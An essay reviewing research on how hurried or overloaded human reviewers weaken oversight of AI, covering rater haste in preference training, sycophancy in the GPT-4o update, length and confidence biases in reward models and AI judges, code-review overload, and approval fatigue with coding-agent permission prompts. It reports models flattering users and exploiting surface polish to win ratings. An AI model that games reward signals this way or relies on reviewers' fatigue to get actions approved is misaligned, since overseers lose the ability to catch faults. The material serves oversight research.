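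Real training also makes models more capable, which can hide the loss. If the limit rises from 2 to 3 during training, one-minute ratings lead to a true value of 1.99, almost the same as at the start, although a balanced output would now have a true value of 2.45. Meanwhile, the raters' score rises by half. A developer who saw approval rise and correctness stay flat, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, might conclude that training had done no harm, even though all the new ability had gone into polish.

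Economists studied the same problem in pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, describe workers who divide their attention between several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Critics argue that teachers paid by test scores will neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover. Workers paid by the piece may produce more at the expense of quality if quality is hard to measure. In the model, the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be for tasks that compete with it for attention. Sometimes a fixed wage is best, even when good measures of some tasks exist.

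A developer's closest equivalent to a fixed wage is to optimize the model less strongly for the score, for instance by increasing the penalty when it moves away from its starting point. This preserves whatever depth the model already had, but it also gives up some of the improvement the ratings could have brought.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

The strength of that deduction determines how far training exaggerates a preference. Call it β. If training works perfectly, the odds that the model writes one kind of answer rather than another change according to

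$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$$

where r₁ and r₂ are the two reward scores. Suppose raters choose confident answers over cautious ones 55% of the time and nothing else distinguishes them. The Bradley-Terry formula turns that into a reward gap of 0.20. If the model originally wrote both kinds equally often and β is 0.1, it will write the confident kind 88% of the time after training. At a β of 1, it would match the raters' 55%. Real training stops short of this ideal, so the figures show the direction of the effect better than its size.

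Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use this formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and generated 128 replies to each, half agreeing with the user and half correcting the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

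The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen replies agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the others. Selection therefore made the model more or less truthful, depending on which kind of reply the reward model favoured.

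The reward can favour correction even when most raters favour agreement. When a Bradley-Terry model is fitted to the ratings, the result depends on the average of the log-odds, which gives strong preferences extra weight. Suppose raters favour the flattering answer by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten, but favour the correction by 99 to 1 in the tenth. The nine mild preferences add 3.6 to the total log-odds for flattery and the strong one subtracts 4.6, so on average the reward favours correction. Hurried raters might therefore do little harm if they still firmly rejected the worst answers, but they would do more if those answers were polished enough to get past them.

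### When polish stops being a sign of substance

Judging by polish works as long as polished outputs tend to be sound, and training can weaken that connection. Suppose a model's outputs vary in quality before training but always divide effort equally between surface and depth, so that each extra point of surface quality comes with a point of depth. After training on one-minute ratings, each extra point of surface quality comes with only a sixth of a point of depth. A reader who still assumes the old connection will overestimate the depth of every polished answer.

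Raters who rely on such a connection also push the model further towards surface quality. In the earlier example, some raters had learned that a point of surface quality usually comes with half a point of depth. If they have one minute per output, the reward weights surface quality 8.5 times as heavily as depth. Training then raises their estimate of the output's value from 1.58 to 2.02, while its true value falls from 2 to 1.57.

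### Longer answers and what replaced them

Length is the best-studied surface feature that training exaggerates. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained models of about seven billion parameters on three preference datasets. WebGPT contained human choices between long answers to questions. Stack contained answers from technical forums, ranked by upvotes. RLCD had no raters, because a model generated the better answers when instructed to be helpful and the worse ones when instructed to be unhelpful.

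| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer is longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the rise in reward not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins over the starting model, trained on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins over the starting model, trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

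WebGPT's raters preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than chance, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely. Training on those scores lengthened answers from 100 tokens to 230, and almost none of the rise in reward remained when the researchers compared answers of similar length. AI judges preferred answers trained with a reward that counted only length nearly as often as those trained with the learned reward, though the judges may favour long answers themselves.

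The reward models seem to have given length more weight than the raters did because it was easy to learn. Their confidence remained low on most training pairs, and their high-confidence predictions, right or wrong, usually favoured the longer answer. When a reward model overweights length in this way, a small bias from raters' haste could grow even before the language model's own training starts.

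Singhal and colleagues didn't study time pressure. The bias appeared in forum votes cast without a timer and in preferences that didn't come from people, so it can arise without time pressure. A preference for length also isn't always a mistake. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often favour detailed answers, which are naturally longer.

Developers have since tried to remove the bias, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each model compared a wrong solution with a correct one of similar length, and then with the same correct solution padded to almost three times the length. An older model did no better than chance on the first comparison but often chose the padded solution over the wrong one. Several newer models had the opposite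 bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one.

All five also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When a correct answer contained such a phrase, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Hurried raters might reward a surface feature like a confident tone, but the study didn't link this preference to rating conditions.

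Removing one surface feature from the reward may only strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, but also more overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

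When developers stop rewarding one surface feature, most of the freed effort can go to whatever else raters see at a glance. In the effort example, suppose surface quality is split into formatting and tone, and the squares of formatting, tone and depth add up to 3. With one-minute weights on depth, training gives formatting and tone 1.22 each and depth 0.20. If developers stop rewarding formatting, tone rises by 0.49 and depth by only 0.08.

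Lamparth and colleagues found that, for each of 30 published methods for removing such biases, the reported evidence was not enough to show that the method had removed a bias rather than replaced it with another. Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but the new bias may appear only in the answers a language model writes after training with that reward model.

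### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

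OpenAI's tests had mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend far longer with each model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No test before the release measured flattery. OpenAI released the new version because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The episode resembles the effort example in that approval rose while quality fell, and the people who looked more closely had noticed something wrong. But OpenAI doesn't name time pressure as a cause. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on "short-term feedback", which refers to when users voted, not how long they read. More reading time helps only with faults that a reader can find in the text. A user can read a flattering answer slowly and still like it, because the harm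 may appear only after they act on the advice.

OpenAI also describes its explanation as an early assessment. It doesn't compare versions of the model trained with and without the votes, so the size of their effect is unknown. Shapira and colleagues suggest another reason why users' votes might encourage agreement, though they haven't tested it. People who rate answers to their own questions may reward answers that repeat their own misconceptions, which an independent rater may not share.

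### Would a developer notice?

Raters' explanations are a weak check on their choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to each choose the better AI answer in 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify it. People didn't object to 91% of the 200 swaps. Psychologists call this choice blindness and first found it with photographs of faces.

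In about a third of the swaps, people wrote a justification that fitted the answer they had originally chosen. They remembered something of it, so the result doesn't mean that 91% of choices were arbitrary. In a fifth, they praised features of the answer they had rejected. Most of the other justifications were vague enough to fit either answer, such as "Good response. I like it". The researchers didn't vary the time limit, and the page showed only one answer, which made the swap harder to spot. But a developer who asks hurried raters for reasons to filter out careless choices may get plausible reasons for choices the raters never made.

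Wu then trained reward models on a public set of 160,800 human preferences after randomly swapping some of the labels. The average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers halved when Wu swapped about 16% of the labels for a small reward model and 33% for a larger one. Standard accuracy, the share of test pairs that the reward model puts in the right order, hardly changed at first. With 20% of labels swapped, it had fallen by only 2.5 percentage points in the small model.

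Random labelling errors can shrink the gap between two answers' reward scores without reversing their order. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if raters choose the better answer 90% of the time, the gap is 2.2. Swapping a fifth of the labels at random reduces that share to 74% and the gap to 1.05. The better answer still scores higher, so a test that checks only the order would not detect the change.

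The weaker signal still affects results when developers use the reward model to choose answers. For each of 200 prompts, Wu generated 64 answers, had a reward model choose the best, and measured the quality of that choice with a reward model trained on the original labels. When half the labels used to train the choosing model were swapped, its chosen answers were no better than random ones, yet the scores it gave them rose as it chose from more candidates. Its scores also correlated more strongly with length than the clean model's did, even though swapping half the labels had left them with no information about quality or length.

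Hurried raters would tend to make mistakes in the same direction, so random swaps don't model haste. Wu also swapped 30% of the labels only among the closest pairs, which nearly destroyed the signal. Swapping the same share among the clearest pairs left it largely intact. Close pairs take longest to judge, so haste may cause errors where they do the most damage.

Standard accuracy would be even less likely to reveal a bias that raters share, because the test labels usually come from the same kind of raters as the training labels. In the earlier example, 90% of one-minute raters chose the polished, empty answer. A reward model that also chose it would agree with 90% of their test labels on that pair. To find the error, a developer would need some labels from people with enough time to check the answers.

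### Could strain also shift the ratings?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters' mental state could also produce a shared bias. They hypothesize that people under sustained strain, for example after reading a lot of distressing material, come to prefer answers that immediately comfort and validate the user. They haven't tested this on raters. Most of the evidence they cite for such strain comes from content moderation, and they say that direct evidence from preference rating is limited.

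They calculate how such a shift could survive averaging. If strain affects 20% of ratings and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose a comforting answer, the overall share of comforting answers chosen rises by three points, however many raters take part. Raters who share a workplace may also make similar errors. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

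The same arithmetic would apply to haste, since raters at one vendor often share the same timers. But strain and haste would need different tests. If the strain hypothesis is right, a rater's preference for comforting answers should grow with exposure to distressing content, and a company could check this in its own records. An effect of haste should depend on the time allowed for each item and appear even in the first hour of work.

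### Do tests, rubrics and AI judges escape the bias?

Much of the reward in current training now comes from automatic tests, written lists of criteria called rubrics, and AI judges, rather than directly from people's ratings of outputs. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI mentions rewards for correctness, safety and following the company's rules for model behaviour, alongside what users like. A computer can run every test on every program without the time pressure that human raters face.

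Even a partial reward of this kind can help a lot. Suppose in the effort example that half the reward comes from one-minute ratings and half from a check that gives depth its full weight. The combined weight on depth is 0.58, and the model settles at a true value of 1.93 instead of 1.63. That recovers about four-fifths of the loss, which is a strong reason not to assume that hurried ratings determine how a modern model behaves.

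The benefit depends on whether the check measures depth. The person who writes the tests may also be short of time. An hour spent writing a test that scores a million outputs is a much better use of time than an hour of individual ratings, but any omission in the test carries over to all million scores. In Wen and colleagues' work, programs came to pass two easy tests without becoming much more correct. Shapira and colleagues regard a bias in rewards from such tests as a failure of specification, because a properly written test should distinguish good results from bad ones. Such a failure might result from the test writer's deadline, but not from the raters'.

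Rubrics can miss qualities that people recognise but haven't put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compares a model that predicts preferences from stated criteria alone with a fuller model. The researchers examined up to 200 items on each of 16 tasks for which the fuller model predicted people's preferences much better. The fuller model's advantage doesn't prove that the rubric missed anything worth rewarding, because that model may also have learned people's biases. A rubric that ignores charm and fluency will predict hurried ratings less accurately but may be a better guide to quality.

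AI judges don't face the time pressure that human raters do, but some still prefer longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured how AI judges respond to padding, with a positive score meaning a preference for longer answers. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter answers at −0.12. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five judges tested chose the complete one at least 88% of the time, so some of them could tell padding from substance, at least when the difference was this clear.

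Other surface features also influence AI judges and reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared both with people on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. AI judges chose flattering answers about 75–85% of the time, while people chose them about half the time. Across five features, including length, jargon and vagueness, the models' choices differed from those of the majority of people in 39.4% of cases. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), all nine AI evaluators rewarded cover letters that closely matched the wording or content of the job advertisement.

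The bias towards lists in the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested may come partly from human ratings. In a sample of the models' training data, people had chosen the answer with a list over the one without it 65.5% of the time. In controlled pairs, the models preferred the list 89.5% of the time, and people's preferences were similar. The bias towards vagueness is harder to attribute to raters, because the models favoured vague answers much more than people did. Replacing people with AI judges can therefore remove one bias and add another.

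AI judges can also change their choices under pressure. Wu asked 15 of them to choose between answers, then told them that the answer they had rejected was much better and that they should reconsider. Among the 13 models with usable results, the median judge switched 91% of the time. A developer can avoid this by not arguing with the judge, but a persuasive answer might have a similar effect.

An AI judge could check answers more deeply than human raters if developers gave it sources, a search tool and far more computing time than they could afford in human hours. But developers could lose some of this advantage if they choose the judge that agrees most often with quick human ratings, because this favours a judge that makes the same mistakes as the hurried raters.

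## How well do people review AI work in use when there is too much of it?

People check a smaller share of AI work as its volume grows, and they comment less on what they do check. It is less clear how many more faults get through, because most records include only the faults that somebody later noticed.

A developer can decide how many outputs to send to raters. Once agents are in use, their output determines how much there is to review. Let N be the number of items that arrive each week, c the share that people review and t the time they spend on each. These have to fit into the reviewers' total hours, H:

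$$N \times c \times t = H$$

If N doubles and H stays the same, reviewers have to halve the time per item, leave half the items unread, or do some of both. Suppose a team has 40 hours a week to review 80 code changes, of which 10% contain a fault. As in the patent example, a reviewer who is still looking for a fault is equally likely to find it at any moment, and finding it takes 15 minutes on average. The table shows what happens when agents double the number of changes.

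| | Changes reviewed per week | Minutes for each | Faulty changes approved per week | Changes waiting after 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the doubling | 80 | 30 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Halve the time for each | 160 | 15 | 5.9 | 0 |
| Review half, approve the rest unread | 80 | 30 | 9.1 | 0 |
| Review half, let the rest wait | 80 | 30 | 1.1 | 800 |

When reviewers spend half as long on each change, they miss more than five times as many faults, although there are only twice as many to find. Approving half the changes unread lets even more faults through, because reviewers find more faults in the first minutes of a check than in the last. Letting changes wait maintains the standard of review, but the backlog grows by 80 changes a week.

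### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It counted their pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are added to the shared program. The monthly number per active developer rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

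| | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |

The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of changes they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for detailed feedback, and they approved most of the extra changes without comment.

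The company's records don't show how long anyone spent reading. If each reviewer's total hours stayed the same, these figures imply that time per reviewed change fell by more than a third, and time per line by nearly two-thirds. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. But that includes time spent waiting, so it doesn't mean reviewers read them more slowly.

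People may also approve without commenting because they checked carefully and found nothing wrong, or because the AI reviewer had already pointed out the problems they used to comment on. The fall in comments suggests shallower human review, but it doesn't prove that the combined review by people and AI got worse.

### Would reverts reveal shallow review?

At this company, the share of changes that were reverts, which undo earlier changes to the shared program, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that many defects and maintenance problems don't show up in reverts or early fixes.

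Developers revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide to undo the change instead of repairing it. Suppose every 100 changes contain four obvious faults and 20 subtle ones. Automatic tests stop three of the obvious faults. Careful reviewers find ten of the subtle ones, but hurried reviewers find only four. Developers later revert the changes that caused all the obvious faults that got through and one in 20 of the subtle ones.

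Careful review results in 1.5 reverts per 100 changes, and hurried review results in 1.8. If an AI reviewer also stops 40% of the obvious faults that used to get through, the figure for hurried review falls to 1.4. That is lower than with careful review, even though the number of subtle faults let through has risen from 10 to 16.

Real faults can stay in a program for a long time. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 22.7% of the agent-introduced problems detected by code-scanning software were still in the latest version of the projects. Some may be harmless, since such software also flags style issues.

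Low revert rates may also mean the code is good. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared code changes made by five coding agents and by people from December 2024 to July 2025. Developers reverted changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as changes by people, and the agents' code overall was less likely than human code to contain a suspected security weakness. If agents' code is safer, it may need less review, though developers may have given Codex easier work.

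### Conflicting results from open-source projects

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) measured human comments per thousand lines of code in public AI projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the rate fell to 36% of its starting level for changes with detectable AI use and to 46% for other changes. Over roughly the same period, the amount of code submitted by the median regular contributor rose 2.8-fold. Multiplying the two suggests that the number of comments per contributor stayed about the same or rose slightly, but was spread over far more code. AI-written code may also use more lines for the same task, which would lower the rate without any loss of scrutiny.

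Studies disagree about whether people neglect agents' changes in particular. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of agents' changes had no recorded review. But in projects with changes from both agents and people, 29% of agents' changes had no recorded review, compared with 35% of people's. Many of the reviews came from AI systems. By the study's counts, at least one person reviewed about 30% of agents' changes in these projects and 31% of people's. The content of people's reviews differed more, since about a quarter of their comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool.

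Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that human review of AI agents' code changes became more common. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged changes had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the 14% typical of human changes. However, for 40% of agents' changes, the only human reviewer was the developer who had given the agent the task. Agents' changes appear to get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less otherwise.

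*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' changes over seven months. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. The median delay before a review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of a person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second, which suggests a growing queue.

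The researchers think habit under a growing workload explains this better than earned trust, because approvals rose while comments fell. That argument is weak, since better code would also produce the same pattern, and they did not measure code quality separately.

### What reviewers say about the pressure

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. The researchers asked some of those who had reviewed code before AI-written changes arrived how often they now encountered various problems.

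| Problem | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| They felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| They reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

The last two rows fit the idea of legible but worse work, since descriptions had improved while subtle faults had become more common. But reviewers reported spending more time on poorly explained changes, so the longer descriptions may not have explained what reviewers needed to know. One interviewee said of colleagues in a rush that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

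These are opinions from the roughly 9% of invited developers who answered, and those struggling with reviews may have been more likely to respond. Still, the answers relate directly to time pressure, unlike the records of comments and approvals. Using AI to help with reviews was not associated with less difficulty keeping up, perhaps because developers with the longest queues were more likely to use it.

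Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 code reviewers and found that they didn't automatically reject AI-written changes. Their willingness to review a change depended on whether it had a limited scope, a clear reason, evidence of testing and a person who would answer for it. A correct change can lack all of these, and the reviewer then has to work out what the author should have supplied.

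### Permission requests from coding agents

A coding agent may ask for approval many times in one session. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber cites an earlier Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that this had risen to 97% by August 2026.

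A high approval rate doesn't by itself show careless review. If 2% of requests were harmful and users rejected all of them, along with 1% of the safe ones, they would still approve about 97% of requests. Measuring how many harmful requests users miss requires knowing which requests are harmful.

Anthropic had a research vendor test 1,053 paid participants. Partway through each coding session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 participants, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

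If participants rejected 3% of ordinary requests, as real users do, their sensitivity d′ would be about 0.8 and their criterion 1.5, compared with 2.1 and 0.2 for the careful reviewer in the first section's example. On this rough estimate, participants were bad at recognising danger and needed a lot of evidence before rejecting a request. Their criterion may have risen during a session because dangerous requests were rare, as in the prevalence effect among radiologists.

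Participants worked in a test environment where a bad command couldn't damage anything of theirs, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that fewer interruptions were safe. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide to dismiss on those grounds. The comparison covers only one kind of error, because it leaves out how many safe commands each wrongly blocked.

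*Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the automated check in March as a research preview. On 14 August, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, unless users had chosen another setting. Most actions now go ahead without a request for approval, and the check blocks those it classifies as risky. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

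Users scrutinized other decisions more closely. When Claude Code presented whole plans for approval, they rejected 39% of them. This shows that the same users don't approve everything an agent puts in front of them, though they may have rejected some plans because they wanted something else, not because they found faults.

### Insurance claims at 1.2 seconds each

A 2023 ProPublica investigation found that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims* explains that an algorithm flagged mismatches between a patient's diagnosis and the tests or treatments that the company considered appropriate for it. A doctor could then sign the refusals without opening the patients' files.

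Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor as saying it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". This is an extreme case of reviewers giving the verdict that takes the least effort, since disagreeing with the algorithm would have meant opening a file. A long queue may not have been the cause, because the system itself made this speed possible.

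Cigna replied that it uses technology to verify the coding of claims, according to The Hospitalist. But it refused claims on medical grounds, leaving patients with unexpected bills. A doctor's judgement may still have added little in most cases if the work only involved comparing codes against a fixed list. Two members sued Cigna in a federal court in California, alleging that it had not conducted the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require.

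Representative Rodgers also wrote to Cigna about the system. ProPublica reports that her letter cited an overturn rate of about 80% on appeal. That figure came from requests for approval before treatment, a different process, so it doesn't show how many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong.

### Haste or too much trust?

People can approve bad AI work because they lack the time to check it or because they trust it too much to try. Such over-trust is called automation bias, and it can affect even reviewers with plenty of time. A sceptical reviewer with only one minute may approve a change because they found no reason to reject it in time. Extra time should help this reviewer more than one who over-trusts the AI.

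Evidence from code review suggests that both workload and trust in agents make reviewers more lenient. Workload alone should also have made them more lenient towards colleagues' work, but Yu and colleagues found the opposite in projects that received changes from both agents and people. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' changes less often than human ones, but by June they approved agents' changes more often, by ten percentage points. This suggests that reviewers came to trust agents more, possibly because the agents had improved.

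The fall in comments looks more like an effect of volume than of over-trust, because it also affected changes with no detectable AI use. At the company with the doubled output, AI-written changes were about as likely as others to receive a human review. Reviewers' stated attitudes also suggest that over-trust isn't the only explanation. Most respondents in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), also based on answers from 239 practitioners, reported lower initial trust in AI-written changes. But people may not act on their stated doubts, and the study didn't observe them reviewing.

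Users also seem to trust an agent more as they gain experience with it, even when no one sets a deadline. The Decoder describes an Anthropic study in which new users of Claude Code let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users gave it more freedom. This may be a reasonable response to good results. It is over-trust if the agent isn't reliable enough to justify that freedom, which usage figures alone can't show.

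### What EU law asks of human reviewers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks and how it is used.

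*Article 14* will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, which concerns products such as medical devices. It will not cover most code review, because ordinary programming is not a high-risk use.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but it does not specify how much time they need or how many cases they may handle. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing, but the article sets no minimum time for either check. Article 26(2) requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority, according to the guide *Human Oversight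 (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. A trained reviewer with the authority to override a system may still have too many cases to work out when to override it.

A regulator could argue that oversight at 1.2 seconds a case isn't effective, but would have to show this without citing a rule on review time. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on how well oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have been trained. To find out whether staff catch errors, a regulator could add known errors to their normal workload, much as Anthropic's vendor did with dangerous commands.

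## Which staffing and scheduling rules help?

Giving people more time for each case helps if they use it to keep searching, and a second reader catches some of what the first one missed. Changing the order in which people read cases made no difference in a trial with more than a million women. All of this evidence comes from medicine, and no trial described here tested a staffing rule on people who rate AI outputs, so applying the results to them needs justification.

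### Minimum times in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the colon with a camera on a flexible tube, mostly while pulling it back out. Professional societies recommend that this withdrawal take at least six minutes, not counting time spent removing polyps, according to *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition*. In a trial reported in *Impact of 9-Minute Withdrawal Time on the Adenoma Detection Rate* (2020), researchers randomly assigned 1,027 patients to withdrawals of six or nine minutes, paced by a timer. Doctors found adenomas, polyps that can become cancerous, in 27.1% of patients in the six-minute group and 36.6% in the nine-minute group. Among less experienced doctors, the share rose from 23.5% to 36.8%.

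When each patient's search lasted three minutes longer, finding adenomas in one more patient took about 32 extra minutes in total. That is not much time, although some of those adenomas would never have become cancer.

Doctors miss many more adenomas when they search for much less time. NEJM Clinician describes a colonoscopy trial in which four highly skilled doctors examined 200 patients, withdrawing the scope over either three or six minutes, then repeated the withdrawal over six minutes in every patient. The miss rate for adenomas was 48% when the first withdrawal took three minutes and 23% when it took six.

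A rule telling doctors to take longer may work less well than pacing them in a trial. *Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time* (2008) examines one institution's policy of asking its 42 doctors to spend at least seven minutes withdrawing the colonoscope in each examination. Compliance rose from 65% to almost 100%, but the number of polyps found per examination didn't increase over 23,910 examinations. Most examinations had met the target from the start, which left limited room for improvement. Doctors can also meet a minimum time by slowing down without looking more carefully.

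Another group combined an eight-minute minimum for withdrawing the colonoscope with careful inspection techniques. The share of patients in whom doctors found abnormal growths rose from 23.5% to 34.7%, according to *Effect of a time-dependent colonoscopic withdrawal protocol on adenoma detection* (2008). This before-and-after comparison tested both changes together, so the techniques may have mattered more than the time minimum.

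A minimum time for raters could fail in the same way as the seven-minute policy. If the software locks the submit button for 15 minutes, a rater can read for one minute and then wait.

It is also unclear where to set a minimum time. *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection* analyzed 31,780 examinations and found that the predicted chance of finding an adenoma was 13.6% at six minutes, 21.0% at eight and 28.2% at ten. These figures may overstate the benefit of a longer search, because doctors may slow down after they find something, but they show no particular point at which a search becomes long enough.

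### Limits proposed for radiologists

Researchers have based their proposed limits for radiologists on hospital records, not trials. After finding that radiologists reported fewer polyps as the day went on, Obaro and colleagues recommended at least 20 minutes for each CT colon scan, ideally 30, and a break after four scans. They suggested a four-hour session of eight scans with a half-hour break in the middle, which leaves about 26 minutes per scan. A radiologist who took the ideal 30 minutes would finish only seven scans.

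The 20-minute figure comes from the average time for the first scan of the day at the faster of the two hospitals. Radiologists there spent an average of 17.4 minutes on scans with no reported polyp, compared with 34.6 at the other hospital, yet follow-up confirmed polyps or cancer in 12.2% of their patients, compared with 9.5% at the other. The patients may have differed, and the times include looking for problems outside the colon. Still, a 20-minute minimum would mainly have slowed down the hospital with the higher detection rate.

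Ivanovic and colleagues propose a limit of 19 to 26 brain and spine scans per shift. These numbers are the upper limits of the lowest-volume groups in two different ways of dividing the shifts, not the ends of an ideal range. There were 1.34 recorded errors per 1,000 scans on shifts of up to 19 scans and 1.59 on shifts of up to 26, compared with 2.36 overall. The researchers suggest that a limit of 19 could reduce errors by 57%, but a fall from 2.36 to 1.34 is a 43% reduction.

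Such a limit would be expensive. Shifts without an error at this hospital averaged about 34 scans. If the average fell to 26, reading 1,000 scans would take 38 shifts instead of 29. The hospital would avoid about 0.8 recorded errors, or one for every 12 extra shifts, assuming that volume caused the whole difference. Counting unrecorded errors, it would need fewer extra shifts to avoid each one, since it detected only a fraction of its errors.

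Hourly limits allow for differences in shift length. Ivanovic and colleagues cite British guidance from 2012 that allows up to six CT or MRI scans an hour, or two if they are complex, and Japanese guidance from 2022 that allows four. A limit of 26 scans in a nine-hour shift would mean about three an hour. Limits for raters would also need to be lower for outputs that are harder to judge.

### Breaks and the order of cases

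In England, two people read every screening mammogram, usually in batches. Readers may become less alert towards the end of a batch, so if both follow the same order, the women whose mammograms come last would get two tired readers. Having the second reader work backwards should give every woman at least one fairly fresh reader. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested this idea in a randomised trial with 1.19 million women at 46 screening centres.

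Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they read the cases in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they read them in the same order. The researchers had hoped to find five more cancers per 10,000 women, but the 95% confidence interval extends only to four. The new order probably made little difference because an individual reader was about as likely to find cancer in the 40th case as in the first. Readers did recall fewer women for further tests as they went on, recommending this for 6.4% of first cases and 4.6% of 40th cases.

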